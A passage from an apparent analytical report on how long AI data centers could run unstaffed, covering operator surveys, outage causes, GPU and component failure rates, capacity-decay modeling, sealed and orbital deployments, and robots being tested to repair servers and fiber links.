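| Changing the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

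Most of the changes are small enough to be sampling noise, but the difference between operators' willingness to let AI advise them and to let it control equipment is too large for that. They are more than twice as willing to let AI rank alarms as to let it adjust a setpoint, even within a range they chose.

These operators distrust AI in particular, since they rely on conventional software to start generators and chillers. The survey did not specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many answers reflect reports about consumer chatbots rather than experience with specialist tools. They expect opinions to change as operators try those tools. The answers come mainly from conventional data centers, and the few companies that run the largest AI campuses may trust AI much more.

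In 2025, only 22 percent of operators listed lower staffing as a benefit of AI, and most thought current AI was unlikely to replace the people who run the buildings. The share who thought AI would reduce the risk of human error fell from 51 percent in 2025 to 40 percent in 2026.

### Human error and outages

Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) estimates that human error plays some part in two-thirds to four-fifths of major outages. In a survey for the same report, 92 percent of respondents said that human error had contributed to their serious outages, and they split almost evenly between calling the contribution minor, moderate or major. The most common problem, named by 59 percent of respondents, was staff not following procedures, which software would at least carry out the same way every time.

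Automating a site would not eliminate all of these errors, because they include poor procedures, faulty installation and design mistakes, many of which would remain. The figures also leave out the outages that good maintenance and alert technicians prevent, which was common in the Uptime Institute's older incident records.

Two major outages in 2025 began while people were working on the equipment. At a CyrusOne data center, a mistake during cooling maintenance caused a chiller failure that disrupted trading on CME's financial markets for 11 hours. In South Korea, a lithium-ion battery overheated while workers were removing it from a government facility and started a fire that destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Neither accident would have happened that day if the building had been empty, though chillers and batteries will also eventually fail if nobody maintains them.

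Automation also has its own kinds of failure. In late 2025 a defect in the software that manages internet addresses for an Amazon Web Services database spread incorrect records, disrupting thousands of companies, many for several hours. A person making the same mistake by hand would probably have spread it more slowly. ITWeb Africa's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) includes a warning that more automation can cause "different classes of problems".

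Failures in automatic backup equipment are a common cause of power-related outages. In an Uptime Institute survey, 39 percent of respondents with such outages named UPS failures as a common cause, 34 percent named transfer switches and 28 percent named generators. These figures are high partly because a grid failure normally becomes an outage only if the backup also fails, and the institute then blames the backup. The institute also notes that some of these failures start with a mistake in testing or maintenance.

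Outages have become less common as automation has spread. The share of operators who said they had had an outage in the previous three years fell from 74 percent in 2020 to 47 percent in 2026. But Donnellan and colleagues credit redundancy, monitoring and better procedures, along with a growing share of newer and larger sites in the survey, so the trend isn't evidence that having fewer staff reduces outages. Of the operators who had an outage, 89 percent said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

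How removing people would affect outages probably depends on how long they are gone. For a few days or weeks, outages might well fall, because nobody would be changing settings or working on live equipment. Failed configuration changes are the most common cause of major network outages, named by 41 percent of survey respondents who had one. Over several months, outages would probably rise as filters clogged, batteries aged and each new fault used up a spare that nobody replaced.

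## How fast computing hardware fails when nobody repairs it

If the power stayed on but nobody repaired anything, an AI data center would probably lose only a few percent of its chips in the first year. Usable capacity would fall faster, because one broken cable or pump can idle many working chips. How much faster depends on how the site groups its chips, how many spares it has, and whether its software can work around failed hardware.

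### Interruptions and permanent failures

The best public evidence comes from AI training runs, because operators log each interruption. While training Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on data loss in computer systems, attributes 30 percent of the interruptions to the GPUs and the links between them, and 17 percent to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. At that rate, 100 GPUs would have about eight interruptions a year from these faults, five from the GPUs and their links and three from memory.

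Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, also report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. With eight GPUs per server, the usual number for H100 machines, that is again about eight hardware interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, though this count includes drives, switches and cables. GPU memory was the largest cause, at 23 percent. Faulty GPU processors had once been the largest, but Meta cut their share to 7 percent by fixing specific faults and isolating malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta sees a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as many per GPU as in the smaller job, so a rate from one cluster may not hold for another.

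Many interruptions leave the hardware usable. According to estimates cited in *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, a restart on the same machines was enough for 22.7 percent of interruptions across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. At Llama 3's rate of eight interruptions per 100 GPUs, between 2 and 6 percent of GPUs a year would need more than a restart. The rate of permanent failure is probably lower, because this range includes GPUs that work again after a reset and counts some machines more than once. In the 32,000-GPU job, for example, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven servers.

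Older GPUs can fail much less often. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs, a model from 2017. Restarts fixed 50 of the 58 incidents that year. The other eight needed new parts, but only one of those parts was a GPU, which gives an annual GPU failure rate of 0.8 percent. The rate may be higher for new GPUs, because second-hand ones have already survived the period when early failures occur.

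Newer chips seem to have more faults. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the previous generation, possibly because they have more memory. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days among 504 of Nvidia's later B200 GPUs, or about 22 per 100 GPUs a year. However, Nvidia recommends only a software restart, GPU reset or reboot for at least ten of the 17.

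According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported that 2 to 5 percent of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month and that much of it needed repair by the vendor. At those rates, 22 to 46 percent would fail within a year. If IBM was counting eight-GPU servers and each failure came from one GPU, 3 to 7 percent of GPUs would fail each year. Five percent a year is therefore a reasonable round estimate of the permanent failure rate for current AI chips, though the true rate could easily be half or double that.

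### Links, drives, pumps and power supplies

Individual network links are more reliable, but large sites have many of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba in which 0.057 percent of the links between servers and rack switches and 0.051 percent of the switches failed each month. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, uses a much higher failure rate, with each link lasting five years on average. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first link failure in under half an hour. At Alibaba's rate, 100,000 links would have one failure about every 13 hours.

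Much less public data exists on pumps and power supplies in AI halls. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) gives a full set of failure rates for a proposed data center in space. These are planning assumptions, and real parts on the ground could fail more or less often.

| Part | Failures per 100 parts a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, including its memory | 2 to 6 | Estimate from Llama 3, probably high |
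| Link from server to switch | 0.7 | Alibaba data in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| Rack switch | 0.6 | Alibaba data in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| Optical or electrical transceiver | 2.5 | Assumed by Turyshev |
| Storage module | 3 | Assumed by Turyshev |
| Power converter | 1.5 | Assumed by Turyshev |
| Power-distribution unit | 3.5 | Assumed by Turyshev |
| Pump | 4 | Assumed by Turyshev |

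The 32,000-GPU job offers a rough check on the storage figure. Solid-state drives caused 4.4 percent of its interruptions, or about 3.7 a year per 100 servers. A growing number of these came from a firmware bug that locked drives into read-only mode, which made them look worn out. Cooling faults inside the servers caused only two of the job's 678 interruptions.

### The decay model

If the same fraction *f* of working chips fails permanently each year, the fraction of the original chips still working is 1 − *f* after one year, (1 − *f*)² after two years, and (1 − *f*)^*t* after *t* years.

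If 5 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, about 77 percent would still work after five years (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). At 2 percent a year, 90 percent would still work, and at 10 percent, 59 percent would. Half the chips would have failed after about 34 years at 2 percent a year, 13.5 years at 5 percent and 6.6 years at 10 percent.

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but real hardware tends to fail more often when it is new and when it wears out. In Meza's study of Facebook's solid-state drives, failures rose at first as the drives detected weak memory cells, fell once they stopped using those cells, and rose again with wear. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a small language model, describes a new cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily failure rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent as engineers dealt with recurring faults. A site that lost its staff soon after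 opening would therefore lose hardware faster than one that had already run for a year.

Wear is harder to predict for AI chips. The cluster studies above cover between two months and a year, so they provide little evidence of how a GPU behaves in its seventh year at full load. The formula probably underestimates failures beyond about five years.

### Why usable capacity falls faster

A chip is only useful if the equipment around it works. Hong and colleagues point out that one failed link or memory module can take a significant part of a GPU cluster offline, because many services shut down a degraded machine rather than run on it. Providing a spare for every link and module would be too expensive and use too much energy.

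The effect of GPU failures depends on how many chips have to work together. The table assumes that 5 percent of GPUs fail each year, at random. The third column is for software that can use a server only if all eight of its GPUs work. The last column is for a rack of 72 linked GPUs, the size of Nvidia's large AI racks. Its software needs any 64 of them to work and treats the other eight as spares.

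| Years without repair | GPUs still working | Servers with all 8 GPUs working | Racks with at least 64 of 72 GPUs working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 66% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 44% | 73% |
| 3 | 86% | 29% | 28% |
| 5 | 77% | 13% | 1% |

With spares, the racks are barely affected in the first year, but during the next two the spares run out and most racks can no longer run as their owner intended. By the fifth year almost none can, although 77 percent of the GPUs still work. The lost capacity can be recovered if the software can run on 60 GPUs per rack, or on 50. Serving a finished model to users is usually easier to adapt in this way than training is, because separate groups of GPUs can answer separate requests.

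Cooling and power failures can shut down larger groups of GPUs at once. Suppose each row of racks depends on one pump and one power-distribution unit, with the failure rates that Turyshev assumes. After five years, about 82 percent of rows would still have a working pump and 84 percent a working power unit. Combined with the GPU failures, this would leave 53 percent of the original capacity. If each row had two of each and needed only one of each, 73 percent would remain, close to the 77 percent that would remain if only GPUs failed.

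A cooling failure also leaves little time to react. Turyshev calculates that without coolant, a 5-kilowatt computing module weighing 25 kilograms would heat up by about 0.4°C a second and use up a 25-degree margin in about a minute. Automatic controls have to cut the power within seconds. The chips should survive, but they would sit idle until the coolant flowed again.

### What spares and software can do

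The simplest way to run for years without repair is to install more hardware than necessary at the start. If 5 percent of GPUs failed each year, a site would have to start with 29 percent more GPUs to still have full capacity after five years, or 67 percent more for ten years. This assumes that the extra GPUs are already connected and fail at the same rate as the rest. Spares on a shelf would age less, but a person or robot would have to install them.

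Real clusters carry far fewer spares because their owners expect repairs. In the cluster that Lablup studied, three of the 63 servers were spares. Failures there were also concentrated in a few servers. Three servers accounted for more than half of the times that operators or software excluded a machine from a job, so leaving out a few bad machines could prevent many failures with little loss of capacity.

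Fault-tolerant software reduces the time lost to each failure. Meta's newer method avoids restarting the whole job by splitting it into replicas of several thousand GPUs, each of which trains on its own share of the data. If a GPU fails, only its replica stops. When the repaired replica rejoins, it copies the latest state from the others. Salpekar and colleagues tested recovery on 98,000 GPUs and found that each failure stalled training for three minutes instead of ten. They estimate that the share of time spent on useful training rose from 44 to 80 percent.

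Without repairs, the site would still gradually run out of servers and have to continue with fewer or smaller replicas.

Software also has trouble with machines that are only partly broken. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59 percent of large jobs had at least one machine that slowed down without stopping. Those jobs took about 35 percent longer on average. Lablup's own operators had no measurements of individual training steps, so they could find slow machines only by comparing speeds across jobs. Automatic retries at the same site eventually restarted training in four of 12 cases (33 percent), compared with 12.5 percent for manual recovery. At an unattended site that relied on these retries, training would still often remain stopped.

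### Sealed data centers under the sea

A few companies have run servers where technicians can't reach them. In June 2018, as part of Project Natick, Microsoft sank a steel cylinder with 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. It filled the cylinder with dry nitrogen, cooled it with seawater, and supplied power and data by cable. Nobody could open the cylinder until Microsoft raised it in July 2020.

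Six of the 855 servers that Microsoft tracked underwater failed in just over two years, compared with eight of 135 in a control group on land. Those are annual rates of about 0.3 and 3 percent. The land group was small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. Microsoft suspected that it helped to keep the servers in nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and to have nobody bumping into them. Hong and colleagues describe people causing similar problems in ordinary data centers, where moving one fiber-optic cable to reach another can disturb working links.

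At Natick's rate, about 98 percent of servers would last five years without repair. But these were ordinary cloud servers that drew about 280 watts each, and a single AI GPU can now draw 1,000 watts or more. The two-year test was also too short to reveal much about wear. The result is good evidence that a sealed, clean and undisturbed hall can reduce failures, but it is little help in estimating how long AI servers would last in one.

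Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had no data centers left underwater and was not building any more, although the head of its cloud operations said the project had worked. The company did not give a detailed reason. One drawback is that installing faster chips requires bringing the whole vessel to the surface.

Chinese companies have gone further commercially. Highlander put its first commercial module in the sea off Hainan in 2023 and added a second, with more than 400 servers, in early 2025. In October 2025, builders finished the first 2.3 MW of a planned 24 MW underwater site near Shanghai, powered mainly by offshore wind. Neither project appears to have published failure counts that could be compared with Natick's.

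### Computers in orbit

Satellites are an even stricter test because sending a technician is nearly impossible. Starcloud, a US start-up, launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 in November 2025. It has since raised $250 million to run AI models in orbit (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*).

Google followed on October 1, 2026, with a satellite carrying four of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it uses in its data centers. The mission will measure how well the chips withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures, according to Rojas (2026), *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*. By the end of the month, the satellite had sent back its first AI response, according to Beals (2026), *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*.

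Much larger systems are still plans. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). It has 72 GPUs and should launch in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*).

None of these flights can yet provide a useful failure rate. Even if all four of Google's chips ran for a year without a fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 50 percent a year. The satellites show that AI chips can work with no one nearby, at least for a while.

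### A data center repaired by robots

Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, modeled what it would take to keep a 1-megawatt data center running in orbit for years. The design has ten active 100-kilowatt spacecraft and one in reserve. Each active spacecraft holds 20 five-kilowatt computing modules that robots can swap.

The model multiplies the number of parts of each type by an assumed yearly failure rate. For example, 200 computing modules that fail at 12 percent a year need 24 replacements. The total for all types is 70.2 repairs a year. Planned refresh, which replaces working hardware on a schedule, adds far more replacements. Turyshev assumes that the operator replaces computing modules every four years, storage every five, and most other equipment every six to 15.

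| Work for 1 MW | Operations a year | Robot-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing failures | 70 | 87 to 172 |
| Planned refresh | 323 to 349 | About 422 |
| Inspection, stock and cargo handling | Not counted | 50 to 100 |
| Total | 393 to 419 | 560 to 700 |

The data center would also need to keep 21 spare computing modules to be 99 percent confident of covering six months of failures, although it would expect to use only 12. If deliveries stopped, the 21 spares would last about ten months on average.

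At 1 GW, the same workload would take 560,000 to 700,000 robot-hours a year, or 64 to 80 robots working nonstop. That is a minimum, since robots also break down, wait for parts and travel between jobs. Turyshev assumes each robot works 3,500 productive hours a year, which raises the number to between 160 and 200. Allowing for busy periods, specialized tools and reserves brings the total to about 250 to 350.

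About three-quarters of the refresh operations replace computing, storage and network equipment, mainly because better versions have come out, so a site that only has to keep running could skip these replacements. Only repairing failures would take 87,000 to 172,000 robot-hours at 1 GW, or 25 to 49 robots working 3,500 hours each. The number of robots needed would rise slowly, because some of the planned refresh replaces batteries, pumps and valves before they wear out.

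### What changes on the ground

Turyshev's numbers are useful for scale, but a data center on Earth differs in ways that would raise the workload in some respects and lower it in others. The failure rates have to allow for radiation and the stress of launch, and Turyshev thinks the rate for computing modules could be wrong by a factor of two to four. Spares would take six months to reach orbit but might take only days to reach a site on the ground. Equipment that only a spacecraft needs, such as solar arrays and thrusters, accounts for only about 4 percent of the assumed failures.

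The model also leaves out much of what breaks in an ordinary data center. It has no diesel generators, chillers, cooling towers, air filters or grid connection, and orbit has no dust, damp or weather. Maintaining this equipment and dealing with those conditions would add to the robots' work, and many of the jobs involve heavy or awkward parts.

A bigger difference is that Turyshev's data center is designed for robots. Each module slides out of a standard slot and has connectors that line up by themselves. Most existing data centers have crowded racks and loose cables that suit human hands, so a robot could take much longer to make the same swap, or fail more often.

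Turyshev's design also still needs people. Robots would swap computing modules automatically, but a person on the ground would control them when they replace pumps, valves and batteries. If a connector jammed or a part bent out of shape, astronauts might have to visit. Turyshev wants no more than one operation in 1,000 to need help from outside the robots' normal recovery routines. At 1 GW, with about 400,000 operations a year, that limit would still allow more than one such case a day.

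Reaching even that level will take a lot of testing. Turyshev rates machinery for frequent, automatic module swaps at about 3 or 4 on space engineers' nine-point scale of technology readiness, because the evidence so far comes from factories and laboratory rigs.

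## Robots that handle servers, cables and drives

Robots have worked in data centers for years, but mostly on simple jobs with one kind of object, such as fetching backup tapes. Several companies are now testing robots that repair live equipment. Repairing a faulty network link is a good measure of their progress, because robots can do the early steps but not yet the later ones.

### How technicians repair a link

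Longer links in a data center run through glass fiber, with a transceiver at each end. Hong and colleagues list the usual fixes at Microsoft for a link that fails, or keeps dropping out and recovering. Technicians move on to the next one only if the fault comes back:

1. Reseat the transceiver by unplugging it and plugging it back in. This restarts it and may also improve a corroded electrical contact.
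2. Clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber. Dirt can block some of the light, often intermittently, depending on temperature, humidity and vibration. A fast link may have eight fibers in one cable, and the technician has to inspect each of them.
3. Replace the transceiver.
4. Replace the cable, which usually means laying new fiber in the channels beside and above the racks.
5. Replace the server's network card, the switch, or the circuit board in the switch that holds the port.

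Many cables come with transceivers permanently attached, so there is no joint to clean. If reseating doesn't work, the technician has to replace the whole assembly.

Hong and colleagues call reseating surprisingly effective but give no success rate. If it fixes most faults, a robot that can only reseat would handle most link tickets. But an unattended hall would also need robots for the other repair steps, or it would slowly lose the links that reseating could not fix.

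### Microsoft's two prototypes

Hong and colleagues built one robot for reseating transceivers and another for cleaning. The reseating robot is an arm with a narrow gripper that slides between the cables hanging in front of the ports, gently moves them apart and grips the tab that technicians pull to remove a transceiver. It puts no pressure on the fiber or its connector. The team kept the gripper small and light to avoid bumping nearby cables.

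The cleaning robot is a separate unit. Either the arm or a technician plugs in a transceiver with its cable still attached, and the unit then works through a fixed sequence:

1. Cameras and recognition software identify the type and size of the transceiver and cable.
2. A small gripper pulls the two apart.
3. A camera inspects the transceiver and the end of each fiber without touching them, which avoids the damage that handheld tools can cause.
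4. The unit cleans any part that fails the inspection, using wet and dry methods for different kinds of dirt.
5. It puts the parts back together quickly, so that they don't get dirty again.

The unit inspects eight fibers in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained technician can. The whole operation takes a few minutes, including the time the arm needs to unplug the transceiver and plug it back in. If the unit can't confirm that both parts are clean, it calls a person.

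Robots would save time mostly by starting sooner, since a technician may also need only a few minutes for the repair itself, but an ordinary ticket takes days. Robots could also do preventive work. For example, if several transceivers on one switch had needed reseating, a robot could reseat all the others during a quiet period. Technicians do little of this today because it takes time and can disturb working links.

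The prototypes cover only the first two steps. Hong and colleagues say the arm could also carry spare transceivers and replace a broken one, but they had not tried to lay new fiber. A gripper made for one transceiver also can't remove a switch. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure*, a web page about its current work, lists fiber installation among the tasks its robots perform but gives no test results.

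Variety in hardware has been one of the biggest problems. A large cloud company uses tens of transceiver designs. The end that plugs into the switch is standard, but the end that people grasp differs in shape, color and stiffness. Microsoft's team learned to build in more flexibility than it first needed.

### Reaching through the cables

In a 2025 follow-up, *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues tested how reliably a robot can reseat a transceiver when other cables are in the way. The robot photographs the pull tab with two cameras and works out its exact position and shape. It then takes six pictures from three positions and builds a rough 3D model of the surrounding cables in seconds. A more accurate scan of the whole switch needs more than 50 positions and takes a few minutes.

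Next, the software searches for the shortest path to a point just below the tip of the tab. Most path-planning software treats every object as an obstacle, but this software lets the gripper push cables sideways or down. It doesn't let the gripper push them up, because a cable above the gripper could get caught when it closes. The move counts as a success if the gripper stops within a millimeter of the target with only the correct cable above it.

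The planning software succeeded in 92.6 percent of 1,000 simulated scenes. It received the exact position of every cable, so these tests did not measure how well the cameras worked. The complete robot succeeded in 25 of 30 trials on real equipment, or 83.3 percent. With so few trials, the true rate could be between about 66 and 93 percent.

Most of the failures were at the edges of the switch, where ties bundle the cables together. A second attempt would raise the success rate from 83 to 97 percent if failures were random, but a robot that can't reach an edge port the first time will probably fail again. Sarantopoulos and colleagues tested only moderately crowded switches with a single row of cables. Real racks can be much denser, with up to 96 transceivers per switch. The robot had trouble with black tabs in poor light, and its cameras could not handle transceivers mounted sideways or upside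 down.

Even so, a robot this reliable could already save technicians a lot of work in a staffed hall. At Alibaba's failure rate, a site with 100,000 links would have about 57 link failures a month. If reseating could fix all of them and the robot failed one time in six, technicians would be left with nine or ten a month. With no one to fix those, an unattended hall would lose more than 100 links a year. The 2024 prototypes each worked at a single rack, so to cover a whole hall Microsoft would need either a robot for every rack or a way to move robots between racks.

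Robots that can lay new fiber are further off. A robot has to tell one cable from dozens that look the same, then thread a flexible cable past the others without damaging them. *TRACE* (2026), a robotics paper from September, covers only the tracing part of replacing a cable. It describes a system that follows cables of a single color through clutter and moves objects aside to see hidden sections. In 110 real scenes, the system did better than earlier methods and general AI models such as ChatGPT 5.2.

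In *CRAFT*, Chen, Chitambar and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that uses one or two grippers at a time to thread a cable around five types of fixture. Rollers in the gripper keep the cable from jamming. The team ran 160 trials on a test board, which is a much easier place to work than a crowded tray above a row of running servers.

### What robots do in data centers now

The table below separates tasks that robots do regularly from those still at the pilot, prototype or planning stage. The levels are rough estimates on Microsoft Research's scale from 0 (all manual) to 4 (fully autonomous), applied loosely to tasks other than repair.

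| Task | Example | Status | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching backup tapes | Robot arms in tape archives | Routine | 3 |
| Destroying old drives | Google's adapted factory robot | In use | 2 to 3 |
| Taking apart old servers and drives | Molg's machines at an Amazon site | In use at one site | 2 to 3 |
| Switching fiber connections | Robotic patch panels | Commercial product | 3 |
| Pressing power buttons | Meta's robot finger | In use | 2 to 3 |
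| Patrol and inspection | Robot dogs | Early use and pilots | 2 to 3 |
| Moving racks | Meta's self-driving robot | Shown in 2023, under evaluation | 2 |
| Managing inventory | Meta | Under evaluation | 2 |
| Handling drives in a working data center | Google's mobile robots | Test | 2 |
| Swapping cables | Meta's two-armed robots | Supervised pilot | 2 |
| Reseating server parts | Meta's arm on a scissor lift | Pilot | 2 |
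| Reseating and cleaning transceivers | Microsoft's arm and cleaning unit | Prototype | 2 to 3 |
| Swapping whole servers | SoftBank's cableless rack | Planned test | 3, if it works |
| Laying new fiber | Laboratory systems | Research | 0 |

The oldest uses involve storage. Data Center Frontier's *Robots in the Data Center* notes that robotic arms have long retrieved backup tapes in the archives of Google and of supercomputing centers. This is much easier than repair because every tape has the same shape and sits in a known slot. Microsoft's Project Silica, an experimental archive that stores data in glass, also uses robots. According to Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a web page about a robotics team that shares its name with the cable-routing system, engineers designed the storage system around the glass, along with small robots that carry the pieces between machines.

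Robots also handle retired equipment. Data Center Knowledge reports that Google engineers searched existing factory robots for one that could destroy failed hard drives, and that the job needed no machine learning. According to GeekWire, Amazon uses machines from the start-up Molg at a Pennsylvania site to inspect and take apart servers and hard drives so that it can reuse or sell the parts. Molg was making "tens" of machines at the time, and Amazon planned to install them at other sites as they became available.

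Success at taking servers apart is weak evidence that robots are ready to repair them, because mistakes in repair can do more damage. Breaking an old server at a recycling site costs Amazon some resale value, but a robot that pulls the wrong cable in a live data hall could stop a training run on thousands of GPUs.

Robotic patch panels work on live networks. A patch panel is a board where many cables meet, and the robotic versions change which fibers connect to each other. Hong and colleagues cite several commercial products and a mobile robot from Nokia Bell Labs that switches fibers and checks the new path. Operators use robotic panels to rearrange networks, but the panels could also help an unattended site survive cable failures. If builders laid spare fibers in advance, a panel could switch from a failed fiber to a spare, and nobody would have to lay a new cable until the spares ran out.

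Robot patrols are spreading too. Data Center Dynamics lists Digital Edge, Digital Realty, Scala Data Centers and Oracle among the companies that tried robots in 2023, and in March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on robot dogs patrolling data centers. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) rates inspection as one of the most promising near-term uses. A robot can follow the same route every night, measure temperatures, look for leaks and check alarms without touching anything. Robots could replace many of the inspection rounds staff now make, but someone still has to fix any problems they find.

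Google has also tested robots in working data centers. Data Center Frontier's *OCP 2024 Spotlight* (2024) describes a video of large robots moving through one of them and handling hard drives and other equipment. Google was especially interested in robots for GPU racks, which are much heavier than ordinary cloud racks and create new safety risks for staff. It was also working with Microsoft and Meta to find other tasks worth automating.

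A short video shows little about how often a robot fails or how much help it needs. In August 2026 Google was still advertising for a senior engineer to lead its data-center robotics (*Principal Hardware Robotics Engineer, Data Centers*, 2026). The job covers installing, repairing and decommissioning hardware, which suggests that Google is serious about the work but has a lot left to do. A second advertisement, *Robotics Automation Technical Lead Manager, Platforms Infrastructure*, describes a multi-year strategy that includes liquid-cooled AI hardware.

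### Meta's trials

As far as is publicly known, Meta has come closest to using robots for repairs in working AI data centers. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* that the company is testing machines from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB for jobs that include swapping network cables, restarting servers, reseating hardware and cutting the power to equipment. This account comes from WIRED's interviews with current and former workers, not from published test results.

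At Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, two Watney robots with two arms each have worked on cabling since June 2025. They work under human supervision and are slower than technicians. Meta is also testing robots at its site in New Albany, Ohio. According to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, a robot arm on a scissor-lift base is on trial in Ohio for jobs such as reseating components. Techstrong.it also lists inspection, rack transport and inventory among the tasks under evaluation.

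Meta already uses a much simpler robot, a mechanical finger that presses the power button on machines such as Mac minis. It can save a technician a trip across the building. Most data-center servers don't need one because software can turn them off and on remotely.

Robots can make up for being slow by working longer hours. A robot that worked at a third of a technician's speed, but 24 hours a day, would get as much done as a technician on an eight-hour shift. However, Meta's workers complain that the robots spend too long charging, and a supervised robot can only work while its supervisor is working.

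One Meta worker said that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually eliminate up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles, but the system doesn't yet work well enough to run alone. TechRadar turned this estimate into a warning that robots could replace 80 percent of data-center technicians, which is a much bigger claim.

Even if the worker is right, staffing would probably fall by less than 80 percent. Suppose ten technicians do a site's cabling, enough to keep two people there at all hours. An 80 percent cut would leave only enough work for two technicians. But it takes about five people to keep one post staffed around the clock, so the site would have to employ five, share the post with another trade or leave some faults until morning. A Meta spokesperson told Ars Technica that the industry needs more workers, not fewer. That may well be true while companies are building so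 many data centers, even if each one needs fewer people.

### Special machines, new racks or humanoids

Companies disagree about what a data-center robot should look like. Microsoft's researchers favor many small machines that each do a few tasks. They argue against humanoids because the human body is badly suited to the work. Racks can be 52 units high, or about 2.3 meters, and lifting heavy equipment out at head height is hard even for a skilled technician. Fingers often don't fit between the cables, so technicians sometimes pull on a cable to get a transceiver out. A thin gripper can remove the transceiver while disturbing the cables less.

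Small machines that share parts are also cheaper and easier to repair than one large robot, and a company can add them gradually. This approach has some support from construction, where the tool maker DEWALT and August Robotics built a robot that only drills holes in concrete floors for racks and other equipment. Data Center Frontier reports that in a pilot it drilled more than 90,000 holes, 99.97 percent of them accurately, at up to ten times the usual speed. But a concrete floor varies much less than a rack full of cables. Specialized machines can also become obsolete quickly, because a gripper made for today's transceivers may not fit the next generation.

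The Japanese telecoms company SoftBank is redesigning the rack. SoftBank (2025) announced a rack with no power or network cables between it and the servers, so that a robot can install a server by pushing it into place. SoftBank's *Inside Look* (2025) explains how the connections work:

- Clips on the server grip a metal bar at the back of the rack that supplies power.
- An optical connector joins the network even if the server is slightly out of line.
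- A similar connector joins the cooling pipes automatically.
- A floating structure guides the server into position as it slides in.

To replace a server, a transport robot would bring the new one to a lifting robot. The lifting robot would find the right slot with a camera, a QR code and lasers, then push the server in. The rack accepts standard commercial servers if they have a special adapter, so SoftBank doesn't need manufacturers to redesign their machines.

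SoftBank planned to test the rack and robots at its data center in Tomakomai, Hokkaido, which was due to open by the end of March 2027. It hopes to use the design later at its other sites and eventually run data centers without human intervention. The tests will have to show whether the connectors stay reliable over many swaps.

The design avoids the hardest part of the robot's job, much as Turyshev's orbital data center does with modules that slide out of standard slots. But pulling out a whole server because one GPU has failed also takes the other GPUs out of use, at least until a replacement is in place, and somebody still has to repair the server elsewhere or throw it away. The metal bars, pipes and optical connectors in the rack can also fail, and a robot that only pushes servers in and out can't fix them. Existing halls would also need new racks.

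The main argument for humanoids is that those existing halls have doors, aisles, tools and handles that suit people, so a robot with roughly human size and reach could in principle work there without any rebuilding. One humanoid could also do many jobs, including some too rare to justify a special machine. Google's August job advertisement lists experience with humanoids for "flexible, human-centric data center tasks" among its preferred qualifications, along with remote control of robots for complex repairs. The same engineer would also oversee mobile robots and robot arms, so Google doesn't seem to have settled on one design.

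Humanoid Guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment* reports that Hyperscale Data plans to use 143 humanoid robots at its Michigan data center campus, starting with 30. The Chinese firm Agibot would supply them, and assembly is expected to start in the third quarter of 2026. If the stated purchase value of $13.4 million covers all 143, each robot would cost about $94,000. The plan shows that some companies are willing to pay for humanoids, but it doesn't show that the robots can service servers.

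Outside data centers, humanoids are still in early commercial use. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a four-year plan to put them in warehouses, subject to successful trials. *Agility’s New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports large orders for a humanoid due in 2027, though the orders are conditional, according to company filings. Warehouse work is also easier than data-center repair, because a robot can pick up a box without millimeter precision, and dropping one doesn't stop the rest of the warehouse.

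Better software could make humanoids more competitive. Data Center Frontier describes AI models that learn from recordings of experts, who know how to handle a stiff cable or check that a latch has closed. These skills are hard to write down as rules, and a robot that could learn them might cope with the mixed equipment and temporary cabling in older halls. But the same software could run a special-purpose arm, so it would not determine which type of robot is best.

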